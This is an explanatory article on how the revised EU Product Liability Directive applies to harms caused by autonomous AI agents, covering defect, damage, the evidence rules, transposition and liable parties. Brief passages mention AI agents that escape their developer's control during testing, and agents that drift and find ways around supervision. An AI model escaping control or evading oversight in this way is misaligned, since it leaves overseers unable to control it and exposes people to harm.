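# Does the revised EU Product Liability Directive cover harms from autonomous AI agents?

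## What the directive is and why no separate AI liability law accompanies it

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products do to people, even if they took every care. It replaces Directive 85/374/EEC of 1985 and counts software and AI systems as products. It covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Because it is a directive, each of the 27 member states has to write its rules into national law before they bind companies.

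An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, accounts or devices with little human direction. It might sort someone's files, pay their bills or run their heating. The 2024 directive treats the agent as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for its defects, but it covers only some kinds of harm. If a defective agent destroys the only copy of a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of restoring them. If the agent moves the family's savings into the wrong fund, the family cannot claim under the directive for the lost money alone.

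### What a claimant has to prove

Under Article 10, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. These expectations are those of the public at large, not the particular victim. Poor quality alone does not make a product defective, so an agent is not defective merely because it writes dull emails.

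Damage has a closed list in Article 6:

- death or personal injury, including psychological harm that medicine recognises
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and things used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data, unless someone used the data for professional purposes

The directive's list of compensable harms omits pure economic loss (financial loss that does not result from injury, damaged property or destroyed data), privacy infringements and discrimination.

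Suppose a home agent switches off the boiler during a hard frost and the pipes burst. The owner has to show the water damage. They also have to show that the public is entitled to expect a heating agent not to do this, and that the shutdown burst the pipes, rather than a corroded joint that would have failed anyway. They do not have to show that anyone at the company did anything wrong, which is why this is called no-fault or strict liability. The directive also contains rules on disclosure and presumptions that can make a claim easier to prove in technically complex cases.

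Fault-based liability, the ordinary rule in national law, requires the claimant to show that someone fell short of a duty of care, which product liability does not. AI makes this hard to show. In Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, private-law scholar Mindy Duffourc gives the example of medical AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. When one of them causes harm, it is often unclear who was at fault, or whether anyone was. The same problem arises with an agent that chooses its own steps, because it may do damage even if its developer tested it properly and its user supervised it sensibly. A fault-based claim then fails, but a product liability claim can still succeed.

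National fault law still matters, though, because it can reach people and losses that the directive leaves out. The directive expressly preserves such claims.

### Why software needed a new law

The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity. That definition works for a kettle, and tolerably well for a program inside one, since the program is part of the product. Lawyers disagreed about whether it covered a program that someone downloads on its own or uses over the internet, which is how most people use AI. In the preamble to the 2024 directive, the European Union acknowledged that new technologies, including AI, had caused legal uncertainty about the word "product".

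Article 4 now explicitly includes software in its definition of a product. The preamble adds that this applies whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

### Producers and operators

The revised directive covers one of the two parts of the original plan. In 2019 the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, which dealt separately with those who make a technology and those who run it.

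The group argued that producers should bear no-fault liability for defects in physical and digital products, including defects that appear after release while the producer still controls updates. It also wanted to remove the development-risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

The group proposed no-fault liability for operators of technology that exposes others to increased risk, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. It defined the operator as whoever controls that risk and benefits from the operation, who need not be the owner. A company that continues to shape the system remotely and supplies its data may have more control than the person who switches it on, and the group thought the company should then be liable. People who use less dangerous systems would have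 to choose, monitor and maintain them properly, and would be liable only if they failed to do so.

Most of the advice on producers is now law, except that the 2024 directive keeps the development-risk defence. The advice on operators did not become law, although Parliament took it up in a 2020 resolution drafted by Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the file, the resolution called for no-fault liability for operators of high-risk AI systems and fault-based liability for operators of other systems. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), objects that no-fault liability could be disproportionate if it applied to every user of a high-risk system, including people with no expertise. Her objection is reasonable for an individual who rents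 an agent, but weaker for a bank or hospital that deploys thousands.

On 28 September 2022 the Commission published two drafts, neither of which proposed no-fault liability for operators. One was a revision of the 1985 directive, aimed at producers. The other was an AI Liability Directive that would have left fault-based liability in place and made such claims easier to bring.

### What the AI liability proposal would have added

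Article 3, one of the proposal's two main tools, would have let national courts order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. Claimants would have had to show that their claim was plausible, but could have asked for the order before suing, which matters to someone who cannot yet tell whether they have a case.

Article 4 would have created a rebuttable presumption of causation, meaning that the court would treat the causal link as proved unless the defendant disproved it. The claimant would still have had to establish the other elements of the claim, including fault. For systems not classed as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where proving causation was excessively difficult.

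According to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, the proposed AI liability directive would also have covered damage to companies and organisations, whereas the 2024 Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons.

The proposal still had serious gaps. Duffourc's main complaint is that it did not address fault itself, so a claimant who could not identify a careless person would have gained little from a presumption of causation. Frattone points to a recital that excluded damage "caused by a human assessment" where the AI system had only supplied information or advice. Many agents do more than advise, so this exclusion would have mattered less for them than for older decision-support tools, but the gap on fault would have mattered a good deal.

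### Why the Commission withdrew it

The two drafts soon stopped advancing together. Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, reached a provisional deal on product liability on 14 December 2023. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, another official file history, shows that the negotiators dropped two of Parliament's proposals. One would have exempted small software makers where another company would be liable, and the other would have refused compensation for lost data worth less than €1,000. The directive appeared in the Official Journal on 18 November 2024.

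The AI liability proposal stalled while the same institutions finished the AI Act, the EU's safety regulation for AI systems. The Commission sent an updated version in July 2024, and Parliament's legal affairs committee ordered an impact study. By then opponents could argue that the new product liability rules had made the proposal redundant. When the internal market committee debated it on 28 January 2025, the committee's rapporteur Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, wanted to reject the text and see how the 2024 directive worked first. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, called the proposal "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic" and reported that stakeholders knew of no case that existing law would not cover.

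Voss, now the legal affairs committee's rapporteur, defended the proposal by arguing that companies already faced 27 different national liability laws and that common rules could reduce some of the differences. But he also said the proposal should be dropped if it added no value.

The Commission listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, giving "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Voss warned of a "Wild West". The internal market committee nevertheless sided with the Commission, and Voss's own EPP group was part of the majority. The committee's opinion, which Parliament dates to May 2025, called the law premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. The formal withdrawal appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025.

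Supporters in Parliament blamed the technology industry for the proposal's withdrawal, and the timing encouraged suspicion because US Vice President JD Vance had just attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. The Commission has kept to a different explanation. In October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela told members of Parliament who wanted the law back that there had been "big reluctance by the Council to take this forward" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Earlier accounts mostly support him. Sasdelli describes national diplomats as indifferent from the start, and both Frattone and Duffourc thought the proposal weak before the Paris summit. American pressure may have determined when the Commission withdrew the proposal, but national governments had never supported it.

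The loss of the proposed AI liability law hurts some claimants more than others. Someone injured by a defective agent can use the evidence rules in the 2024 directive, but someone who loses only money, or whose complaint is against the business that deployed the agent rather than its manufacturer, must generally rely on national law without the help the proposal would have given.

### When the rules start, and where

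The starting date needed a correction. As first published, the 2024 directive applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive continued to apply to those placed on the market before that date. A product placed on the market on 9 December would have fallen under neither. In April 2026 the Council of the EU's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) treated this as an obvious error in every language version, and the text now reads "after 8 December 2026".

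A product's release date determines whether the old or new rules apply, even if the harm occurs later. A product is released, or "placed on the market", when it is first supplied in the EU, paid or free, in the course of a commercial activity. If a business uses a product without first supplying it, the date of first use counts instead. An agent released in November 2026 that injures someone in 2028 therefore stays under the old rules, unless it was changed enough in the meantime to count legally as a new product.

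Governments had until 9 December 2026 to pass their national laws, and many were going to be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that three states had finished and twelve had drafts. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the German law on 8 October and that it appeared in the federal gazette on 27 October. Austria has since produced only a ministry draft. Consultation on it closed on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not sent parliament a bill.

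| Latest known stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft (late summer 2026) | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public movement (late summer 2026) | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

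Some entries may already be out of date. The Dutch and Slovak bills were before parliament in the summer, with adoption expected in the autumn. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) gives November as the target for Bulgaria's parliamentary vote.

The national laws will also differ. Article 3 forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than the directive, with some exceptions. The one most likely to matter for AI concerns the development-risk defence, which protects manufacturers from liability for undiscoverable defects. Finland's draft leaves the defence out, as Finnish law already does, while Germany keeps it for most products. A manufacturer could therefore be liable for such a defect in an AI agent in Finland but not in Germany.

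### What a claimant can do where the law is late

The Commission can act against a government that misses a directive's deadline, starting with a letter of formal notice. In September 2026, it gave governments two months to answer such letters about other directives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). This puts pressure on the state but does not compensate the victim.

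The victim also cannot cite the directive itself against the manufacturer. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), the EU's Court of Justice held that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company. Paola Faccini Dori had tried to cancel an English correspondence course, relying on a consumer directive that Italy had failed to put into national law.

It left two other routes. National courts must interpret existing national law in line with a directive as far as possible, a duty that the Court had set out in *Marleasing* (1990). Where the old statute uses the broad term "movables", a judge may be able to interpret it as including software. But judges need not contradict the statute's wording, a limit that Austrian courts could quickly reach. The Austrian Product Liability Act of 1988 defines a product as a movable *physical* thing, which is hard to apply to a cloud-based agent. It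 also makes victims of property damage bear the first €500, a deduction that the new directive abolishes but that a judge could not easily remove through interpretation.

The remaining route is to sue the state. Under *Francovich* (1991), a government that fails to carry out a directive must compensate people for the resulting loss if the directive was meant to give them rights, if its text makes clear what those rights are, and if the failure caused the loss. In *Dillenkofer* (1996), the Court added that missing the deadline is in itself a serious enough breach for such a claim. The directive's right to compensation seems likely to meet the first two *Francovich* conditions. The claimant would still have to show that the product was defective and that they would have won against the manufacturer under the law the state should have passed.

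As of early December 2026, the new rules do not yet cover any products, and no court has applied them. The first judgments involving AI agents can come only after an agent released under the rules harms someone.

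## The case that the directive covers AI agents

Several provisions of the 2024 directive closely describe AI agents, though it never mentions them by name. Software is a product under Article 4(1), even if it runs only on its maker's servers. The directive also covers some connected services. If an appliance maker controls the voice assistant that operates its appliances, the assistant is legally a component of them.

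The directive also accounts for software that changes after sale. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features (Article 7(2)(c)). The reason, given in Recital 32 (one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles), is that people may legitimately expect a manufacturer to design its software and algorithms so that they do not behave dangerously. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour therefore "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm", so it would have a weak defence in arguing that nobody programmed its AI agent to act as it did.

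That sentence is in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but does not create obligations by itself. A maker cannot use the unexpectedness of a product's behaviour as an excuse. However, Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove a defect, and unexpected behaviour does not automatically make a product defective.

### Responsibility after release

Under the 1985 directive, a producer could escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. This works well for ladders. It works badly for an agent that its maker may rewrite every month. The 2024 directive keeps the defence in Article 11(1)(c), but Article 11(2) removes it if the defect comes from any of these causes and the cause is within the manufacturer's control:

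- software, including updates and upgrades
- a connected digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions
- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification, meaning a change large enough in law to make the result a new product

A manufacturer has control if it supplies components, updates or modifications, or consents to someone else supplying them. It also keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, whether or not it does. It does not consent to another company's add-on merely by making it technically possible to connect the add-on or by recommending a brand.

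Suppose a company releases a household agent in January 2027 and hosts it on its own servers. In March it issues an update that lets the agent schedule tasks without asking the owner. In May the agent leaves the garden irrigation running and floods the owner's cellar. The company argues that the January version would have asked first, so the defect arose after release.

The defence fails if the flaw was already there in January. If the March update introduced it, Article 11(2) rules out the defence because the company supplied that update. The company might instead argue that both versions were sound and that the agent learned the habit in April from the household's routine. But Article 11(2) covers software in general, and recital 50 lists machine-learning algorithms among the things for which a manufacturer remains liable after release.

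The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a company can be liable for harm if it could have issued a necessary update and did not. If attackers hijacked the agent through a weakness that needed a patch, for example, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the weakness emerged after the agent's release. The company has a stronger defence if it offered the patch and the owner never installed it.

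Courts normally judge a product's safety as of its release, but if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, they judge it as of the date that control ends. A company that releases an agent in 2027 and still hosts it in 2031 therefore cannot rely on the safety expectations of 2027.

Liability can differ for a downloaded agent. Suppose the same company sells a version that runs on the owner's computer, cannot receive updates and learns from the owner's files for a year. The company probably lost control of the agent when it sold it. If so, it can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale.

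However, the company has to prove that the defect, and not just the harmful act, arose after the sale. If the company designed the agent to learn without adequate limits, the owner can reply that the unsafe design existed on the day of sale. The owner might also argue that a company that builds in learning consents to the changes that learning produces, and so never lost control of the agent. No court has decided this. The company has a better case if the owner installed a plug-in that the company never approved.

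Agents that escape during testing raise a separate problem. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the views of Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who notes that a manufacturer can plead that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether it is enough for the company to say that it did not want this. Recital 49 suggests that it is not, because the manufacturer has to prove that another person caused the product to leave. A company whose agent escaped on its own has no other person to blame, although it could still argue that it never placed the agent on the market.

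### When a changed agent becomes a new product

Article 4(18) has two tests for a substantial modification. The first applies any threshold that product safety law already sets for the product. The AI Act sets such a threshold, based on the conformity assessment that high-risk AI systems must pass before sale. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

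Most household agents will probably fall under the directive's general test instead. That test treats a change as substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing hazard or raises the level of risk. An update or continuous learning can meet this test. Recital 40 treats the modified product as new from when the change happens.

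An upgrade can probably bring an agent already in use under the 2024 directive. For example, an agent released in November 2026 to draft emails falls under the 1985 directive. If its maker upgrades it in June 2027 so that it can unlock doors and run the cooker, the upgraded agent probably falls under the 2024 directive, because both its purpose and its dangers have changed. An update that only corrects its spelling leaves it under the 1985 directive.

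A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year limit on claims. An injured person normally loses the right to compensation ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear, unless they have already sued. For an agent released in January 2027, the ten years end in January 2037, but a substantial modification in 2030 would extend the period to 2040. Ordinary updates do not restart the limit, so a company that improved its agent every week without ever making a substantial modification could argue in 2037 that the limit had expired, even if almost nothing of the first version remained.

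A business that substantially modifies a product without the original maker's consent and then supplies the result becomes a manufacturer. For example, a start-up that retrains someone else's office agent to advise patients on drug doses is liable for what it sells. It avoids liability only if it proves that the defect relates to a part its changes did not affect.

The rules on substantial modification are easier to apply to a dated upgrade than to gradual change. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that product law assumes discrete changes, while agents adapt continuously. In their view, an agent that chooses among documented tools or looks up documents does not raise this problem, provided its maker assessed that behaviour in advance. But an agent that retrains itself on users' data may undergo a substantial modification if its maker did not plan and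 test for this.

The hardest case for Nannini and colleagues is an agent whose behaviour drifts. An agent may build up memory over many sessions, combine its tools in untested ways or find ways around supervision, without any single event that turns it into something else. The test for software changes in EU product safety guidance was written with firmware updates in mind. After drift, the original risk assessment may describe behaviour the agent no longer shows, and it is unclear whether anyone has supplied the product anew. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework".

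The objection mainly concerns the safety rules and is weaker against a compensation claim. Recital 40 already treats continuous learning as a possible modification and sets a date for it, so the agent does not have to be supplied again. The owner of the flooded cellar does not need to show a substantial modification, because the agent was released under the new rules and its maker still controls the software. The objection is much more serious for someone harmed in 2028 by an agent that was released in 2026, before the new rules applied, and has since drifted without a major update. To use the new rules, that person would have to show that the drift became a substantial modification after the starting date.

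Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers save dated snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies to distinguish drift from ordinary variation. The snapshots would also be valuable to a claimant who could obtain them.

### How a claimant can prove the case

*EU product liability reform*, a memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes the evidence rules as the reform's main consequence for consumers. Claimants must prove the damage without special help, but the directive helps them in several ways to prove the defect and the causal link.

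The first is disclosure. Under Article 9, a claimant who has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the company to hand over relevant evidence. In the irrigation case, photographs of the cellar and the app's record that the agent opened the valve might be enough. The company may have to compile new documents, and the court can require it to present technical material in an understandable form. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can restrict access to trade secrets. The company can also ask for the owner's evidence, such as the instructions they gave the agent.

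Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company may hold some of the most useful logs, and national law determines whether a court can order it to produce them. National law also governs disclosure before a lawsuit begins. The withdrawn AI liability proposal would have set common rules for such disclosure.

If a company fails to disclose the evidence it must, the court presumes that the product was defective. Under Article 10(2), the court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that waters the garden all night when its owner told it to water for ten minutes comes close to that example. But if an agent forms a strange plan and carries it out perfectly, its behavior may not look like a malfunction.

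The remaining ground for presuming a defect under Article 10(2) is a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Recital 46 includes products that lack legally required means of logging their operation. Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents whose drift they cannot trace. If they are right, a person harmed by such an agent may be able to establish the presumption with little further proof. But the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

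Fewer safety rules apply to ordinary agents. Nannini and colleagues think the General Product Safety Regulation, the EU's safety law for consumer products, probably does not cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act covers much of this software, but it deals with cybersecurity, not harm that an agent causes while working normally. Someone injured by an agent that was never hacked may therefore have no breach of a safety rule to rely on.

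Once the claimant has established a defect, Article 10(3) has the court presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. Under recital 47, courts base that judgement primarily on similar cases. A flood after a watering error would easily meet this test, but courts will have few similar cases for newer kinds of agent failure.

Article 10(4) is likely to matter most for agents, because it applies when the claimant has seen the company's evidence and still cannot explain what happened. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, as well as having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that the difficulty is excessive but does not have to prove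 it.

The directive does not define "likely". The word must mean less than the high degree of probability that national courts often demand, but it cannot mean mere suspicion. The cellar's owner could point out that the agent opened the valve, that nobody told it to water overnight and that other customers reported the same thing. An owner who could show only that the cellar was wet and that they had an agent would probably fail.

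The company can dispute each of these points, including the difficulty, and can rebut any presumption. It might avoid liability by using its logs to show that the agent sent the command to close the valve and the valve jammed. A company that could not reconstruct its agent's decisions would have little to offer in reply. Bauer and Sisto's study for the think tank ECIPE, *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, called the Commission's draft a de facto reversal of the burden of proof. That overstates the effect of the final text, since the claimant must still show a likely defect, but the practical difference may be small for a company with an opaque agent and poor logs.

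### Who argues that existing law is enough

Some of the industry groups that relied on the directive in 2025 had earlier opposed it. CCIA Europe (2022), which represents technology companies, said it was wrong to consider software a tangible product. EuroCommerce's *Proposed Product Liability Directive revision may undermine Europe's competitiveness* (2023), a joint industry statement, defended the 1985 rules as effective and balanced. Bauer and Sisto argued that standalone software "cannot physically act upon any person or property". This fairly describes a spreadsheet, but an AI agent connected to a valve can cause physical damage by flooding a house.

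*Product Liability Directive*, an article on CCIA's policy site Project DISCO, also warned of an average 25% increase in companies' liability premiums but gave no source. Bauer and Sisto attribute the same figure to the Commission's "own (rough) estimates" of the combined effect of including software, covering more kinds of damage and easing the burden of proof.

The Commission's assumptions are hard to reconcile with an average increase of 25%. It expected that covering software would raise software developers' premiums by 3% to 15%, depending on how far the reform went. Easing the burden of proof would add 4% for makers of complex products such as electronics and medicines. Even with the widest scope, these changes and looser limits on claims would have cost €21 million to €42 million a year across the EU, about 6% of the Commission's estimate of what companies already paid to insure this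 type of liability. Insurers may charge more than the Commission assumed, but the 25% figure is weak evidence that they will.

The industry also won several of the changes it wanted. Project DISCO asked that defendants have their own right to request evidence, that psychological harm require medical recognition, that complexity alone not shift the burden of proof, and that updates not restart the liability period. The final text includes all four changes, except that a substantial modification restarts the period. CCIA Europe nevertheless called the result a missed opportunity, partly because it included all software and AI without sufficient safeguards.

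By January 2025, industry groups were using that broad scope as an argument against a second law, the proposed AI Liability Directive. AmCham EU's *Industry calls for the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) said that the revised Product Liability Directive already extended liability rules to AI and that further, overlapping measures would hinder innovation. This argument works only for the kinds of harm and the defendants that the revised directive covers.

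Insurance Europe's *Updated key messages on AILD*, from the same month, made a similar case on behalf of insurers. The federation said that the directive "already covers AI" and that lawmakers should wait to see its effects. It would leave other damage to national law because, it said, there was no proof that such damage would be central to future AI claims. It also expected product lawsuits to increase in number, value and cost. The federation's earlier *Product liability* warned that changes to the burden of proof would directly affect insurers' ability to offer cover.

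Insurance Europe opposes compulsory AI insurance because it thinks such insurance works only when risks are similar and insurers have enough data, and that AI meets neither condition. Nannini and colleagues describe a patchy voluntary market in which traditional insurers are adding broad AI exclusions, while specialists cover a few narrow risks that they can price. Reed Smith's *The EU Product Liability Directive and why it matters* predicts that the boundaries between product, cyber and technology policies will blur, with more claims against several defendants.

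An insurance exclusion does not reduce what the manufacturer owes, but it may leave a small company unable to pay. The directive does not require companies to carry insurance. It allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance in its first evaluation, due by December 2030.

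Politicians who say Europe has enough law usually mean the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters on 9 October 2026 that EU rules could address the risks of rogue AI systems (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). She said the Act covers the whole life of a model. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Virkkunen repeatedly made the same argument about autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin the following week.

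Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of Parliament, opposed new liability legislation in the plenary debate of 22 October. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, she said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook, although parts of it are not yet in force.

The AI Act, which Virkkunen and Kokalari were defending, is meant to prevent harm. Its heaviest fines reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but none of that money goes to the person harmed. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, made this objection in an interview that Soares cites. In the October debate, Commissioner Síkela was more careful, naming the 2024 directive alongside the AI Act and claiming only that the two covered certain aspects of liability.

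The AI Act can help a victim indirectly, because a breach of its safety requirements can trigger the presumption of defect in Article 10(2) of the directive. Courts also consider a regulator's recall when they assess a product's safety, but under recital 34 a recall does not create a presumption by itself.

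## The case that many harms and many responsible parties fall outside it

Consumer groups accept that the 2024 directive covers AI. They object that it compensates too few kinds of harm and lets victims sue too few of the companies involved.

BEUC, which represents national consumer organisations across Europe, initially argued that an ambitious revision of the 1985 directive could solve many of the problems. *Adapting Civil Liability Rules to the New Digital Technologies* (2022) made this case and warned that a separate AI law might overlap with the directive. But BEUC wanted the revision to compensate every kind of harm and to put the burden of proof on the company in any case involving machine learning.

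Lawmakers granted part of this by adding data loss to the damage covered, easing the burden of proof without reversing it, and scrapping the 1985 directive's €500 threshold for property damage. BEUC had cited a Commission finding that in four out of five cases, victims made no claim because their loss fell below that threshold. When negotiators agreed on the text, BEUC welcomed it as "great news" in *EU to better protect consumers in case defective products cause damage*.

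Its main complaint was about AI services. In *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022), BEUC's Ursula Pachl said consumers would be better protected if a lawnmower shredded their shoes than if a credit-scoring system discriminated against them. That is true of the final directive. (Under the 1985 directive the shoes would have needed to be expensive.)

After the Commission announced it would withdraw the AI liability proposal, BEUC and five other groups sent an *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025). They conceded that the proposal could have been better, but asked for new rules with at least a no-fault approach. They also argued that liability rules cost companies little in advance because they apply only after harm occurs. This argument is too optimistic, since companies buy insurance before anything goes wrong.

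BEUC has since given the subject less prominence. Its list of priorities for the second half of 2025, *Danish Presidency of the European Union* (2025), had a separate entry for the AI liability proposal. The equivalent list for early 2026, *Cyprus Presidency of the European Union* (2025), had no such entry under digital policy. In February 2026 BEUC was opposing changes to the AI Act, in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

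### Which losses count

The table uses the example of a household agent with access to a family's files, messages, bank account and heating. It assumes the family can prove a defect and show that it caused the harm.

| What the agent does | Claim under the 2024 directive? | Other law that may help |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes, but perhaps for little money | Contract law |
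| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No | Contract or negligence law |
| Sends savings to a fraudster | No | Payment, contract or negligence law |
| Leaks private messages | No | Data protection law |
| Floods the home through the heating controls | Yes | Contract or negligence law |
| Contributes to a diagnosed psychiatric illness | Yes | Negligence law |

If nobody can restore the photos, the financial loss may be close to zero, because holiday photos have no market price. The family's distress is a non-material loss, which the 2024 directive compensates only as far as national law allows. The manufacturer may also blame the family for keeping no backup, since Article 13 lets courts reduce compensation when the victim's fault contributed to the damage. That argument seems weak, because the family bought the agent to look after their files.

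The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) objected that covering data loss would create "potentially open-ended liability". This looks exaggerated for lost photos, but more reasonable if an agent deletes the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet. The key is data, and Article 6(2) covers all material losses that result from its destruction, which could include everything in the wallet.

The directive draws an odd distinction between property and data. Property loses protection only if its owner uses it exclusively for work, but under recital 22 data loses protection if anyone uses it for work at all. The stated reason for the stricter rule on data is to avoid too many lawsuits. If an AI agent ruins a freelancer's laptop that holds both invoices and family films, the freelancer can claim for the laptop but not for the invoices.

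The lost savings are pure economic loss. Banks must generally refund payments that a customer did not authorise, but a bank can argue that a customer who gave an agent access to the account authorised its payments. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, finds that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide such a loss between the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader. Consumers already bear 86% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers, according to figures cited by BEUC (2025).

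Companies may also use their terms of service to make the customer bear the loss, as JPMorgan does with its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Article 15 of the directive bans contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to victims, but the ban covers only liability under the directive. The family would have to challenge the clause under the law on unfair contract terms instead.

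For the leaked messages, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a right to compensation, including for distress, from a company that unlawfully processes personal data. The claim is strongest when the company hosts the agent. It is much harder to make if the agent runs entirely on the family's computer, because the agent's maker may never have handled the messages.

The owner can claim for flood damage to walls and furniture with no minimum amount, and so can a neighbour whose ceiling comes down. A home insurer that pays them can take over their claims. If the boiler's manufacturer built the agent into it, Article 6 excludes damage to the boiler itself. If the owner bought the agent separately and connected it without the manufacturer's involvement, the boiler counts as other property and this exclusion does not apply. A company that owns the building cannot claim for the walls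 under the directive, because only natural persons have rights under it.

A diagnosis alone may not be enough for a claim for psychiatric harm, because recital 21 also requires that the illness affect the victim's general state of health. Psychiatric illness often has several causes, and the directive sets no minimum for the agent's share, so whether the agent contributed enough depends on national rules on causation. A successful claimant can recover lost income and the cost of therapy. Someone who becomes ill because the agent gave away their savings could claim for the therapy but probably not for the savings, since the illness did not cause that loss.

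Discrimination alone does not trigger liability under the directive either. BEUC's *Proposal for an AI Liability Directive* (2023) gives the example of an insurer that refuses someone a policy because its AI system used biased or incorrect data. EU equality law bans some discrimination of this kind, including by race or sex in access to goods and services, and shifts the burden of proof once the victim establishes facts that suggest it. But a customer who never sees how the insurer's system works may struggle to find those facts.

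### Who can be sued

People often know that an AI system harmed them but not which company in the supply chain was responsible, as BEUC pointed out in *Joint letter* (2025), its summary of the open letter. For example, a Polish start-up might build the household agent on a Californian developer's model, and an energy supplier might sell it under its own brand.

The start-up is a manufacturer because it developed the agent. The energy supplier is one too, even if it wrote none of the code, because Article 4(10) includes anyone who presents themselves as the maker by putting their name on a product.

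The model is a component of the agent, so its developer is also liable if the model was defective and made the agent defective. But the developer has a special defence if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from the start-up's instructions. The developer has a good argument if the model works well enough for conversation and the start-up gave the model control of a boiler without any temperature limits.

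The family does not have to work out each company's share. Under Article 12, it can recover the full amount from any of the liable companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. This addresses much of BEUC's concern about supply chains, at least for harm the directive covers.

If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. These rules suit physical goods better than cloud software. When a Californian company sells an agent directly to an EU household over the internet, there may be no separate importer. The next party the victim could sue is a fulfilment service provider, a firm that handles warehousing, packaging or dispatch, but software accessed online doesn't need one.

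A distributor is liable if it fails to name its own supplier or a liable company in the EU within a month of being asked. The same applies to an app store, but only if it presents the sale so that an average consumer would think the store, or a trader under its control, provides the product. BEUC wanted online marketplaces to be liable more often, for example when a producer outside the EU does nothing to remedy the harm.

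The open letter's signatories say that victims cannot sue the deployer, meaning a bank, insurer or public body that uses an AI system from another provider. This is right if the deployer uses the system as supplied. But under Articles 4(10) and 8(2), the 2024 directive treats a deployer as a manufacturer if it:

- puts its own name or brand on the agent and so presents itself as the maker
- has someone design or make the agent for it
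- develops the agent for its own use
- substantially modifies the agent outside the original maker's control, then supplies it or puts it into service

The first exception could matter a lot because banks often give their assistants the bank's name, and customers seldom learn who built them. On the last exception, an amendment from May 2023, recorded by the monitoring site Parltrack, would have expressly named deployers who substantially modify software. The final text does not mention them, but Article 8(2) still covers them because it applies to "any natural or legal person".

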